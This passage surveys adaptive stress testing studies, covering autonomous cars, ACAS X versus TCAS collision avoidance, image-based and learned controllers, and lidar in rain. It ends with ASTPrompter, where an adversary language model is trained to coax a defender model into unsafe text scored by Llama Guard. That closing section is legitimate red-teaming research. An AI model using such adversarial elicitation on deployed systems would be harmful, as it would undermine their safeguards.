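In 2020, Koren and Kochenderfer adapted Go-Explore to AST. Their version stores situations in an archive of cells. A cell is a time step combined with a rounded disturbance, so all runs with a similar disturbance at step 20 share a cell. If a new run reaches a cell with a better score than the stored run, it replaces that run. The algorithm repeatedly picks a cell, replays the disturbances that led to it and continues with random ones. It favours cells with few visits and cells from which earlier runs scored well. Defining cells this way doesn't require access to the simulator's state, but it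 is crude, because two runs can share a cell even if the simulated pedestrian is in quite different places.

The crosswalk tests had three levels of difficulty, and each algorithm ran for 100 rounds.

- In the easy version, the reward included the distance between car and pedestrian, and the average disturbance was enough to cause a collision. All three algorithms found collisions, and the neural network's were the most likely.
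- In the medium version, with the pedestrian further back and no distance term, the neural network found no collisions. Tree search found likelier ones than Go-Explore.
- The hard version was the same as the medium one but divided the five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50. Only Go-Explore found a collision.

The medium and hard cases give the clearest comparison because they differ only in the time step. Tree search can fail when a run has more steps, even if the situation on the road is the same. A likely reason is that random accelerations cancel out more over 100 short steps than over 50 long ones, so random rollouts are less likely to move the pedestrian far off the usual path.

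Go-Explore is better at finding a first failure than at finding a likely one. Koren and Kochenderfer therefore added a second phase, the backward algorithm, which trains a neural network from an example path. Training starts near the end of the path, where only a few more disturbances are needed for a collision. The starting point then moves back a few steps at a time until it reaches the start of the run. At each stage, the network can depart from the example if it finds a more likely path.

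The backward algorithm improved the result of every search that had found a collision. In the easy version, it brought the results of tree search and the neural network close to the best possible score of zero. This second phase used batches ten times as large as the first, so some of the improvement may come from more simulation. The algorithm needs an example collision to start from, so it could not improve the neural network's result in the medium version, where the network had found none.

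### From a cheap simulator to an expensive one

The example path can come from a different simulator. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* describes finding a collision in a fast, simplified simulator, then using the backward algorithm to turn it into a collision in a slow, detailed one. This helps when the two simulators give slightly different results, so that the original path narrowly misses a collision in the detailed one.

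Some collisions occur only because of errors in the low-fidelity simulator. To avoid wasting time on them, the researchers limited training at each stage and discarded an example after moving the starting point back five times in a row without finding a failure. These early attempts are short because training begins near the end of the path.

The tests covered four ways in which a simulator that needs little computation might differ from a detailed one, again with the rule-based car. The table shows how many steps each search took to find a collision.

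| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps first | Detailed steps, new network | Detailed steps, network reused from the cheap simulator | Detailed steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filter on the car's measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
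| Simple perception instead of simulated lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 |

The two-stage search always needed fewer detailed steps, but it also had to run low-fidelity ones. In the third row, 112,000 low-fidelity steps saved at most 42,050 detailed ones, so the method is worthwhile only if a low-fidelity step takes less than about 38% of the computing time of a detailed one. This condition is easy to meet with industrial simulators. In a trial on NVIDIA's DriveSim, the backward algorithm found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of a typical direct search would take more than four and a half days. The researchers did not run a direct search on DriveSim.

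Reusing the network from the simulator that takes less compute was fastest when it worked, but in other trials it found no failure where a new network did. The researchers suspect that the reused network no longer varied its disturbances enough. During training, the spread of disturbances around the network's averages shrinks until the network produces hardly any new ones. They recommend starting with the reused network and training a new one if that finds no failure.

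The approach is also biased towards failures that have a counterpart in the low-fidelity simulator. For instance, if a fault appears only with realistic lidar, an example path from a simulator without lidar may lead the search away from it.

### Rewards that come only at the end

Some systems cannot be tested one step at a time. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* reports tests of one such system, software that turns a complete flight plan into a predicted route. The software was part of a commercial flight management system still in development. The search agent chose up to 12 waypoints for a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, along with the wind at each one. A failure was a turn whose predicted length differed from the length calculated from its angle and radius.

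The researchers adapted tree search so that it runs the software only once per flight plan, at the end, and then passes the reward back through the tree. Halfway through each random rollout, they inserted the best disturbance found so far. They compared the adapted search with random simulation, routes from a navigation database, and the cross-entropy method.

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of samples from a probability distribution, keeps the ones that come closest to failure and fits a new distribution to them. It then repeats the process with the new distribution. Failures that were rare at first become common in the samples, and a correction at the end gives their likelihood under the original disturbance model.

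| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation database | 0 | none |
| Random simulation | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |

Tree search behaved much like random simulation for about the first 500 runs, then concentrated on failures it had already found. Its total of 4,394 failures therefore overstates the number of separate faults. Many of the failures came from two waypoints in the same place, and some differed only slightly. In one less obvious failure, two waypoints lay about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

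The study reports a relative likelihood of 13.1 for failures found by tree search, compared with 1 for random simulation and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ for the cross-entropy method. The printed formula divides one log-likelihood by another, but when both are negative, a ratio above 1 would mean a less likely failure. The numbers make sense only as ratios of the likelihoods themselves, which is how the researchers interpret them. Tree search also received more reward for severe failures, so it was not looking only for likely ones.

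The researchers started the cross-entropy method with waypoints about 1 nautical mile apart, instead of the usual 50, to make failures easier to find. Such flight plans are very improbable, so the tiny likelihood partly reflects that choice and not just the algorithm.

The method did get stuck, however, and Moss (2021) examined why in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*. Each new distribution is usually narrower than the last, so if the best early samples all lie near a local optimum, later samples will too. Moss measured this on an artificial function with many dips, one deeper than the rest, running each search 50 times with 100 evaluations per run. When the search started about 71 units from the deepest dip, the best point it found was on average 139 units away, farther than where it started.

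Moss's improved version ended 18 units away on average. It uses every sample, including the poor ones, to build a surrogate model, an approximation of the function that is quick to compute. The search can then evaluate the surrogate thousands of times and run the real function only in promising places. This method takes 11.8 seconds to compute instead of 0.05, so it makes sense only when each real evaluation is slow.

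### Predicting failures before running them

A more detailed kind of surrogate is a world model, a neural network that predicts how a simulation will unfold step by step. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, used one to test three controllers trained by reinforcement learning: one parks a car, one keeps a humanoid robot upright and one drives a car from camera images.

DreamTest learns from the log of the controller's training, so training it requires no new simulator runs. Given a starting configuration, such as a parking layout or the shape of a road, it predicts what the controller will do, what will happen next and whether the run is about to end. It generates several complete runs this way. At each step, it multiplies the predicted chance that the run ends there by the predicted chance that this ending is a failure. The configuration's score is the sum of these products over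 a run, averaged across the generated runs. Only the highest-scoring configurations go to the real simulator.

DreamTest performs falsification rather than AST. It chooses only the starting configuration, not the disturbances during the run, and its score ignores how likely that configuration is. But it addresses the same problem as AST, which is that there are too many possible tests and too few simulator runs.

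With 50 simulator runs each, the best combinations of DreamTest and a search algorithm found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best competing surrogates, which predict failure directly from the configuration, found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 respectively, though the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Imagining the run helped most in driving, where the outcome depends on a long interaction between car and road. It made no significant difference to predictions for the humanoid, whose starting posture largely determines whether it falls.

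These results measure efficiency in simulator runs, not time. The best results came from using ten world models together, each of which took about an hour to train for the driving task. If a simulator run takes 30 seconds, 1,200 runs would fit into those ten hours of training. The best method without a surrogate found 0.7 new driving failures per 50 runs, so it would find about 17 in 1,200 runs, more than DreamTest's 12.2. DreamTest is therefore worth using when simulator runs are slower than this, or when testers reuse the trained models many times.

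An accurate surrogate can also keep a search stuck near known failures. Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic algorithm, which makes small changes to known failures and keeps the versions with the highest scores. In the driving task, about 37 of the 50 runs ended in failure, but 33 of those were exact repeats of logged failures. The surrogate's predictions of danger around a known failure were correct, and the genetic algorithm stayed in that area. Scoring 3,000 fresh configurations and running the top 50 found three times as many new failures.

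## Tests of an aircraft collision avoidance system

The most complete published application of AST is to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace the older Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Lee and colleagues were on the team that validated ACAS X during its development. They tested prototypes in simulation and reported the failures to the developers.

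Both systems track nearby aircraft. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, they give the pilot a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The versions in these tests give only vertical instructions. The systems are the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. Collisions are very rare. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate for jet transport aircraft at about one in 650 million flight hours.

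TCAS follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and checks whether they will pass too close. If so, it calculates whether a climb or a descent would leave more vertical space between them, then picks the mildest advisory that leaves enough.

ACAS X instead looks up the situation in a large table of costs and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. The developers calculated the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision to find the best action in each earlier situation. Like AST, the calculation treats the encounter as a Markov decision process, but it chooses advisories to prevent collisions, while AST's search agent chooses disturbances to cause them.

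### The simulated encounter

The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so Lee and colleagues used the seed-based tree search. Each run covers up to 50 seconds of flight in one-second steps.

The starting positions, speeds and headings come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly near one another, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from radar data. According to Katz and colleagues, the data behind such models covered nine months and much of the continental United States. Lee and colleagues drew starting situations that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision and kept each one fixed throughout its search.

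The disturbances are the pilots' flying decisions. Until a pilot responds to an advisory, the search agent controls the aircraft's acceleration, turns and vertical speed, and the encounter model determines how likely each choice is. Once the pilot responds, the advisory determines the vertical speed and the search agent controls only acceleration and turns.

Every simulated pilot obeys every advisory perfectly after a delay of five seconds for the first advisory and three seconds for any later one. The pilot continues as planned during the first delay and keeps following the previous advisory during later ones. The sensors have no noise, and every aircraft carries the same collision avoidance system.

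The failure event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision.

The search agent in this simulator cannot introduce a bad radar reading or make a pilot ignore an advisory, so AST cannot find failures that depend on either. For example, it could not have found the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, which happened after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory.

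### Failures with two aircraft

Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting situations, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. This rate is a poor guide to how often ACAS X would fail in service, because the starting situations were already dangerous and the search was designed to cause failures. In the other 82 cases, either no failure was possible or the search did not find one.

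The find rate also depends on the search algorithm. Lipkis, Lee and colleagues applied AST to a version of ACAS X for small drones in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (January 2022), using a smaller failure zone of 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They found that deep reinforcement learning performed significantly better than the earlier tree search.

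Lee and colleagues compared tree search with random simulation by giving both the same computing time on a laptop, up to about 2,500 seconds per starting situation. Tree search found more failures as the time increased, and random simulation found none.

However, this comparison limited random simulation to the same 100 starting situations. An ordinary random study draws a new starting situation for every run, so it sometimes begins from one where failure is much easier to reach. MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran such studies on a later ACAS X prototype and estimated a failure probability of about one in 5,700 from nearly six million simulated encounters. Random simulation can therefore find failures of ACAS X if the tester can do millions of runs.

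In one of the failures that AST found, a sensible advisory leads to a near mid-air collision. The encounter happens between about 2,000 and 2,800 feet.

1. The two aircraft turn towards each other, which shortens the time left to react. Aircraft 1, which is above aircraft 2, also changes its vertical speed twice.
2. ACAS X tells aircraft 1 to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. It tells aircraft 2 not to climb, and later to descend.
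3. During the five-second delay, pilot 1 continues as planned, and the aircraft cross in altitude. Aircraft 1 is now the lower of the two.
4. Pilot 1 begins the climb, which now leads towards aircraft 2.
5. ACAS X reverses both advisories, but the pilots take another three seconds to respond. The near mid-air collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

Two aircraft that each move vertically towards the other at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, lose 150 feet of vertical separation during a three-second delay. This is more than the 100 feet that defines a failure.

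The timing depends on an artificial feature of the simulator. The first pilot delay always lasts exactly five seconds, so the search agent can make the aircraft cross during it. Real pilots' delays vary, and the developers of ACAS X assumed random delays when they calculated its table. If the disturbance model included random delays, it would assign a probability to this coincidence, and the ranking of failures might change.

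Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand, and many required flying that is rare in practice. In some, a pilot manoeuvred hard against an advisory during the delay before obeying it. In another, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended quickly. In others, two aircraft were level and safely separated until one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other as they were about to pass.

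These sudden manoeuvres are even less likely in reality than in the model. ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic well before it gives a resolution advisory, and a pilot who knows about another aircraft is less likely to fly into its path. The simulator leaves out the effect of these warnings, so AST ranks this kind of failure too high.

### A coordination fault with three aircraft

The researchers also searched 100 encounters with three aircraft, using 1,000 runs for each, and found failures in 25. This rate is not comparable with the 18% for two aircraft because the three-aircraft encounters did not come from radar data. The aircraft started at equal angles around a circle and flew towards its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened.

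Some of these encounters may have had no safe solution, such as one in which an aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft below it and a third closing from above. Other encounters revealed a fault in how the systems coordinate.

ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. In each pair, one system chooses first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend", so that the two aircraft move apart. With three aircraft there are three pairs, and either aircraft in a pair can go above the other, which gives eight combinations. In six of them, one aircraft goes highest, one goes lowest, and the third receives conflicting instructions and stays level while the others climb or descend around it.

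The other two combinations are circular. In one, aircraft 1 should pass above aircraft 2, aircraft 2 above aircraft 3, and aircraft 3 above aircraft 1, so all three receive conflicting instructions. In the failures that AST found, ACAS X gave all three aircraft an advisory with the same vertical rate, so they gained no vertical separation as they closed horizontally. In one example, a near mid-air collision followed after 38 seconds.

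The developers told Lee and colleagues that the problem was already known and that the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. The result is therefore good evidence that AST can find a real design fault without information about how the system works, but weaker evidence that it finds faults experts have missed. It also doesn't show how often the fault would matter, because encounters between three aircraft are rare and the ones tested started from an artificial arrangement.

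### Searching for differences between two systems

A regulator replacing TCAS with ACAS X also needs to know whether the new system fails where the old one would have succeeded. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) extended AST to search for such cases. The same approach can compare two versions of a program to check whether an update has introduced new failures.

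Differential AST runs two simulations, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. Both start from the same situation and receive the same random seeds. As long as the two systems behave identically, the pilots do too. Once the systems give different advisories, the simulations diverge, and the same seed can produce different disturbances in each. A difference in outcome may therefore come from what the pilots did after that point as well as from the advisories.

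The search agent receives a reward when the tested system fails and a penalty when the baseline fails. If d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances of the tested system and the baseline, and R_E is the failure bonus, the final reward is:

| Outcome | Final reward |
|---|---|
| Only the tested system fails | R_E + d₂ |
| Neither fails | d₂ − d₁ |
| Both fail | 0 |
| Only the baseline fails | −R_E − d₁ |

The log-likelihoods of the disturbances in both simulations are added to this.

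The reward in ordinary AST ranks failures by likelihood alone, but this one also increases with d₂, the distance by which the aircraft miss each other under the baseline system. The scores in the 2020 article suggest that the distances are in feet. If so, another 100 feet of separation in the baseline simulation adds 100 to the reward, the same increase as if the two paths together were about 10⁴³ times more likely. The search agent may therefore select a far less likely failure because the baseline aircraft passed further apart. A fixed reward for a safe baseline would remove this problem.

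The 2018 tests also strongly penalized encounters in which a pilot accelerates heavily against an advisory, because the developers already knew about that kind of failure and wanted to see others. The number of failures found therefore does not cover every kind.

### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, then ran another 2,700 searches for the reverse. Each search kept its ten best paths, which gave 27,000 paths per set. Each search in the first set took three hours on a single processor, so that set took about 8,100 hours of computing.

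| Search | Paths with a failure | Starting situations with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 of 27,000 | 10 of 2,700 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 of 27,000 | 22 of 2,700 |

The search found 39.3% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues call reassuring because random simulations also favour ACAS X. The percentage is weak evidence, though, because a single starting situation can supply up to ten of the counted paths, and these may be small variations on the same failure. Even if all 67 paths were independent, a split at least as uneven as 39 to 28 would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

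Counting starting situations is fairer. If each of the 32 were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about 5% of the time. This count is somewhat better evidence for ACAS X, but it still measures how easily one search algorithm found failures, not how often they happen.

In one failure, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they lost more than 700 feet of separation during the five-second delay and crossed in altitude. ACAS X then strengthened its advisories in the original directions, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no advisory, and the aircraft passed without a near mid-air collision.

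In another case, one aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS prevented the failure by alerting both aircraft earlier. A third failure involved only horizontal turns, but Lee and colleagues could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. The reward counts only the likelihood of what happens after the start, so it does not penalize the search agent for an implausible starting position.

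Some of the TCAS failures began with much more ordinary flying. In one, two aircraft flew almost straight and head-on toward each other at the same altitude. TCAS gave its first advisories just as they crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but the pilots took time to respond, so the aircraft crossed a second time. Their response to the reversal led to a third crossing, where the near mid-air collision occurred. ACAS X gave its advisories slightly earlier and did not reverse them.

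Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain the difference. Both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes reported in 25-foot steps, but ACAS X uses a more sophisticated method with smaller errors and less lag. Unlike a count of failures, this explanation gives an engineer something specific to check.

For the overall comparison, the large random simulations are better evidence. Lee and colleagues reproduce results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the same two versions:

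| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, encounter model from radar data | 5,956,128 | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| Failure probability, second set | 75,173,906 | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| Failure probability, third set | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed advisories | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

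ACAS X reduced the failure probability in all three sets, although the size of the reduction depended heavily on the encounters. It also issued fewer than half as many alerts.

### Collision risk and needless alerts

The low number of alerts helps explain why ACAS X sometimes fails where TCAS does not. ACAS X tends to alert later, when it is clearer whether the aircraft are in danger. This avoids many unnecessary advisories but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

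The developers built this trade-off into the cost table, which assigns a large cost to a collision and a small one to an advisory. If a collision cost 10,000 times as much as an advisory, and other costs were ignored, the system would issue an advisory only if doing so reduced the chance of a collision by more than one in 10,000. A failure that AST finds may therefore result from a deliberate choice rather than a mistake.

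Developers could prevent some sudden-manoeuvre failures by making ACAS X alert whenever two aircraft are about to pass each other, even if both are level and safely separated. But most such encounters end safely without any advice, so nearly all the new alerts would be unnecessary. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers must weigh how likely a failure is against how a repair would affect more common encounters. Developers can find the failure with AST, but they need ordinary random simulation to count the extra alerts.

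Extra alerts could also make pilots less willing to respond. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that pilots do not always comply with TCAS advisories, and that studies have linked fewer nuisance alerts to pilots being more likely to respond. The simulator can't show this effect because its simulated pilots always comply. A change that removed a failure in simulation could therefore increase the risk in real flights.

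TCAS is much more effective when pilots follow its instructions. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that it reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 when both carry it and both pilots respond.

The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months adjusting it to balance safety against alerts, and AST was one of several methods that informed the work. They also flew 279 scripted encounters and spent nine months testing the system in ordinary operations across the United States. Those operational tests led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case, but they do not identify any change to ACAS X prompted by a failure that AST found.

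RTCA, the US body that sets standards for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. The FAA's standard for ACAS X equipment took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS equipment under the old standard.

Many aircraft still carry TCAS, and a collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 renewed the debate about replacing it. Safety recommendations listed in AIN (2026), an aviation news service, include requiring ACAS X on new aircraft and retrofitting it to existing ones that must carry TCAS. They also include a study of whether ACAS X could give advisories at lower altitudes than it does now. A bill summary from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) describes a similar retrofit requirement and lists false alerts and the effects on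 pilots and controllers among the factors to consider when lowering those altitudes.

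## Tests of neural controllers, perception and language models

An engineer can read the rules of TCAS and look up any entry in the cost table of ACAS X, but a neural network has nothing comparable to inspect. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to a rule. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high reward.

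Adaptive stress testing (AST) can test a neural network because it only has to run the network, but the tester can't trace a failure to a faulty line of code. Many networks also take images or text as input, and it is much harder to estimate how likely a changed image is than how likely a gust of wind is.

### A pole on a cart

The likelihood is still easy to define for the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Koren and colleagues describe using AST to test a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that decides how hard to push the cart.

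At each time step, the search agent adds a horizontal force. A failure occurs when the pole tilts past a set angle or the cart travels past a set distance. The step reward is the log-density of the added force under the distribution of natural disturbances. A run without a failure incurs a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times a normalised distance from failure.

This test is simpler than the crosswalk car test because there is only one number to choose at each step. Koren and colleagues present it as an example of how to set up the method and report no baseline or find rate, so it is not evidence of how well AST works on learned controllers.

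### An aircraft that steers by camera

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer tested a harder case in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. The system they tested steers a small aircraft as it taxis at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. Once a second, a camera on the right wing takes a picture, software shrinks it to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, and a small neural network converts the pixels into a rudder command.

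The controller did well in ordinary tests. In 400 random simulations under four cloud conditions, the aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline and was never much more than 1 metre from it after 20 seconds. In the AST experiments, a deviation of more than 10 metres counted as a failure.

A disturbance here is a change to the image. Setting 128 pixels at every step would give an ordinary search far too many possibilities, so Julian and colleagues reduced the choice to one number, δ, the most that any pixel may change on a scale from 0 to 1. A verification tool called Marabou then finds the pattern of changes within that limit that turns the rudder furthest to the left or right. Marabou can check whether any permitted pattern shifts the command by at least a given amount, and the researchers ran ten such checks at a time to narrow down the largest possible shift.

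Marabou needs the network's weights, so the tester has full access to the controller, and only the flight simulator is a black box in this test. Even with full access, the tester can't read the controller's rules.

The likelihood of a disturbance is the density of δ under a normal distribution centred on zero. The reported log-likelihoods are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.01. The table gives some of the tree search results.

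| Largest pixel change allowed | Choices per step | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | 2 | no failure found | – |
| 0.028 | 2 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | 2 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 2 | 11 | −98.1 |
| 0.035 | 6 | 46 | −249.5 |

The most likely failure in the table needs 11 consecutive disturbances of four standard deviations each. Under the assumed bell curve, that is about 10³⁸ times less likely than 11 steps with no disturbance.

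In the last row, tree search also missed a more likely failure. It returned a path with a log-likelihood of −249.5, even though the six choices include both of those in the third row, so the path that scored −147.9 was still possible. A neural-network search agent did better with six choices, at −167, but it took 24 to 36 hours instead of one to six, and its runs began from random positions.

As a baseline, the researchers replaced Marabou with random patterns. At each step they tried 5,000 patterns and used the one that affected the rudder most, which took about as long as running Marabou. With a limit of 0.035, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres off centre.

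This result supports the use of Marabou but undermines the likelihood measure. The measure depends only on the largest pixel change, so a random pattern and Marabou's worst-case pattern have the same likelihood if both reach 0.035. Yet 5,000 random draws at every step produced nothing nearly as harmful as the worst case. "Most likely" in this study means "smallest", and a real camera may almost never produce a pattern like Marabou's.

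The test was still useful for diagnosis. The disturbances darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges and had the most effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues checked this by replaying the search agent's policy from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway otherwise. A developer could add more images of the gaps to the training data, though the researchers left improvements to the network for later work.

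They also suggested testing more realistic disturbances, such as skid marks and puddles. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) studied the same kind of controller but replaced the camera with a model that generates runway images. In simulations from nine starting positions, the aircraft stayed on the runway with both real and generated images. The paper notes that such simulations do not provide a guarantee, because they do not cover every possible trajectory.

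### Lidar in the rain

Rain is a more natural disturbance than a worst-case pixel pattern, and physics gives some guidance on how likely it is. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) tested a self-driving car's perception software in rain. The car's lidar sends out laser pulses and turns the reflections into a cloud of points. One neural network finds vehicles in the cloud, a conventional filter tracks them from one scan to the next, and a second network predicts where they will go.

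The researchers added simulated rain to 123 scenes of city driving, each 20 seconds long and recorded in clear weather. The rain model removes some points, shifts others and adds false reflections from drops. As in the tests of ACAS X, the search agent picks random seeds, and here the rain model supplies the likelihoods.

The failure event is an error in the software's estimate of the world. A tracking failure occurs when a vehicle's estimated position is more than 2 metres off or the software loses the vehicle. A prediction failure occurs when all five leading predictions end more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. The errors cannot cause a crash, because the car's path comes from a recording and does not respond to them.

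Delecki and colleagues compared AST with two baselines. Random search used the same rain model and number of attempts per scene (2,000) as AST. An adversarial attack used the detector's internal calculations to find and remove the points that mattered most, regardless of how likely their removal was.

| Search | Failures counted | Find rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | tracking and prediction | 69.1% |
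| AST, heavy rain | tracking and prediction | 51.2% |
| Random search, heavy rain | tracking and prediction | 25.1% |
| AST, milder rain | tracking and prediction | 31.7% |
| Random search, milder rain | tracking and prediction | 22.1% |
| AST, milder rain | prediction only | 29.3% |
| Random search, milder rain | prediction only | 21.9% |

The attack found the most failures, but it did so by removing points from nearby vehicles until the detector missed them. It found no prediction failures, since the software cannot predict the path of a vehicle it has not detected. AST found more failures than random search in every setting, but it took 90 minutes per scene instead of 60.

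The study reports that the attack removed an average of 8.1% of the points on the vehicle involved, while AST removed only about 0.04%. The second figure is hard to believe, because it amounts to less than one point on any vehicle with fewer than 2,500 points. The table may mix percentages with fractions, in which case AST removed about 4%, roughly half as much as the attack.

In one failure, a car beside the test vehicle drives straight ahead from a traffic light, but with the added rain, the software predicts that the car will turn across the test vehicle's path. A real self-driving car might then brake hard unnecessarily.

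The likelihoods measure how probable a pattern of points is, given that it is raining. In the heavy setting, the search agent could choose a rain rate of 20, 30 or 40 millimetres per hour, and the study gives no probabilities for those rates. A failure in a cloudburst can therefore rank as highly as one in more ordinary heavy rain.

A simpler experiment in the same study shows that the likelihood of a single pattern can be misleading. Each point on one vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing at each step, independently of the others. Every lost point makes a pattern nine times less likely, so AST looks for the failure with the fewest lost points. It found one that removed 15 points in a single step, compared with 112 for the attack, and made the vehicle appear to face almost the opposite way. On a vehicle with 100 points, losing none is the most likely single pattern in a step, but its probability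 is only about 1 in 38,000. A typical step would lose about ten. AST's "most likely" path, with no losses before the failure, is therefore quite unlike what the model would normally produce.

### Many learned pilots in one airspace

Some studies use the name AST but leave out likelihood. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (2023), Guo, Brittain and Wei tested a neural network that keeps aircraft apart by adjusting their speed. Thirty airliners fly along two crossing routes in each simulation, and the network controls most of them.

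The search agent controls one, two or five of the aircraft. Every 12 seconds it makes each one accelerate, decelerate or hold its speed. Its reward is 1 when one of its aircraft comes within 3 nautical miles of another, a smaller amount at distances up to 10 miles, and 0 beyond that. The reward doesn't favour ordinary manoeuvres over bizarre ones, so this is falsification, the search for any failure.

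The baseline chose speed changes at random. The table shows how many of the 30 aircraft were in conflict with another, averaged over 200 simulations.

| Aircraft flown by the search agent | Trained search agent | Random speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

With five uncooperative aircraft, training made almost no difference because random speed changes already caused most of the conflicts. In further tests, some aircraft lost communication and held a constant speed. The trained agent caused more conflicts than random changes in 11 of 12 combinations, and slightly fewer in the other (3.14 against 3.26).

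Guo and colleagues also searched for dangerous settings when no aircraft were uncooperative. Varying the minimum airspeed produced up to 1.60 aircraft in conflict, compared with 1.00 for random settings. Varying the minimum and maximum together produced up to 5.40, compared with 2.60. The network may not have caused all of these failures, because the permitted settings included a minimum of 280 knots with a maximum of 300, which would leave few options for a controller that can only change speed.

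A final search varied the minimum airspeed and also controlled some of the aircraft. It reached 7.00, compared with 4.80 for random choices. Guo and colleagues suggest using the failures to revise the network but did not do so in this study.

### ASTPrompter

Likelihood is harder still to estimate for text, because almost any sentence of ordinary length is new. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the tested language model's own predictions as the likelihood. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

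Perplexity turns this product into an average:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where n is the number of tokens and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, whatever the length of the text. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text predictable.

Perplexity differs from the path likelihood used in earlier AST studies because it adjusts for text length. At a perplexity of 20, a 10-token text has a probability of about 10⁻¹³, and a 20-token text has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. A search based on path likelihood would strongly favour the shorter text, but their perplexity is the same, so the search agent can't gain an advantage just by writing less.

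The system under test, called the defender, is a language model that continues a conversation. The search agent, called the adversary, is a second language model. Each test starts with a harmless comment from Reddit. The adversary adds some text, the defender continues it, and they repeat this for three turns. The failure event is unsafe text from the defender, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a classifier that gives text a score between 0 and 1. The adversary's reward has three parts:

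- the unsafety score of the defender's reply;
- the unsafety score of the adversary's text and the reply together;
- the average log-probability of the adversary's tokens according to the defender, multiplied by a weight γ.

The last part is γ times the negative logarithm of perplexity. It applies whether or not a failure occurs, so a harmless but very predictable text can outscore an unsafe, unusual one.

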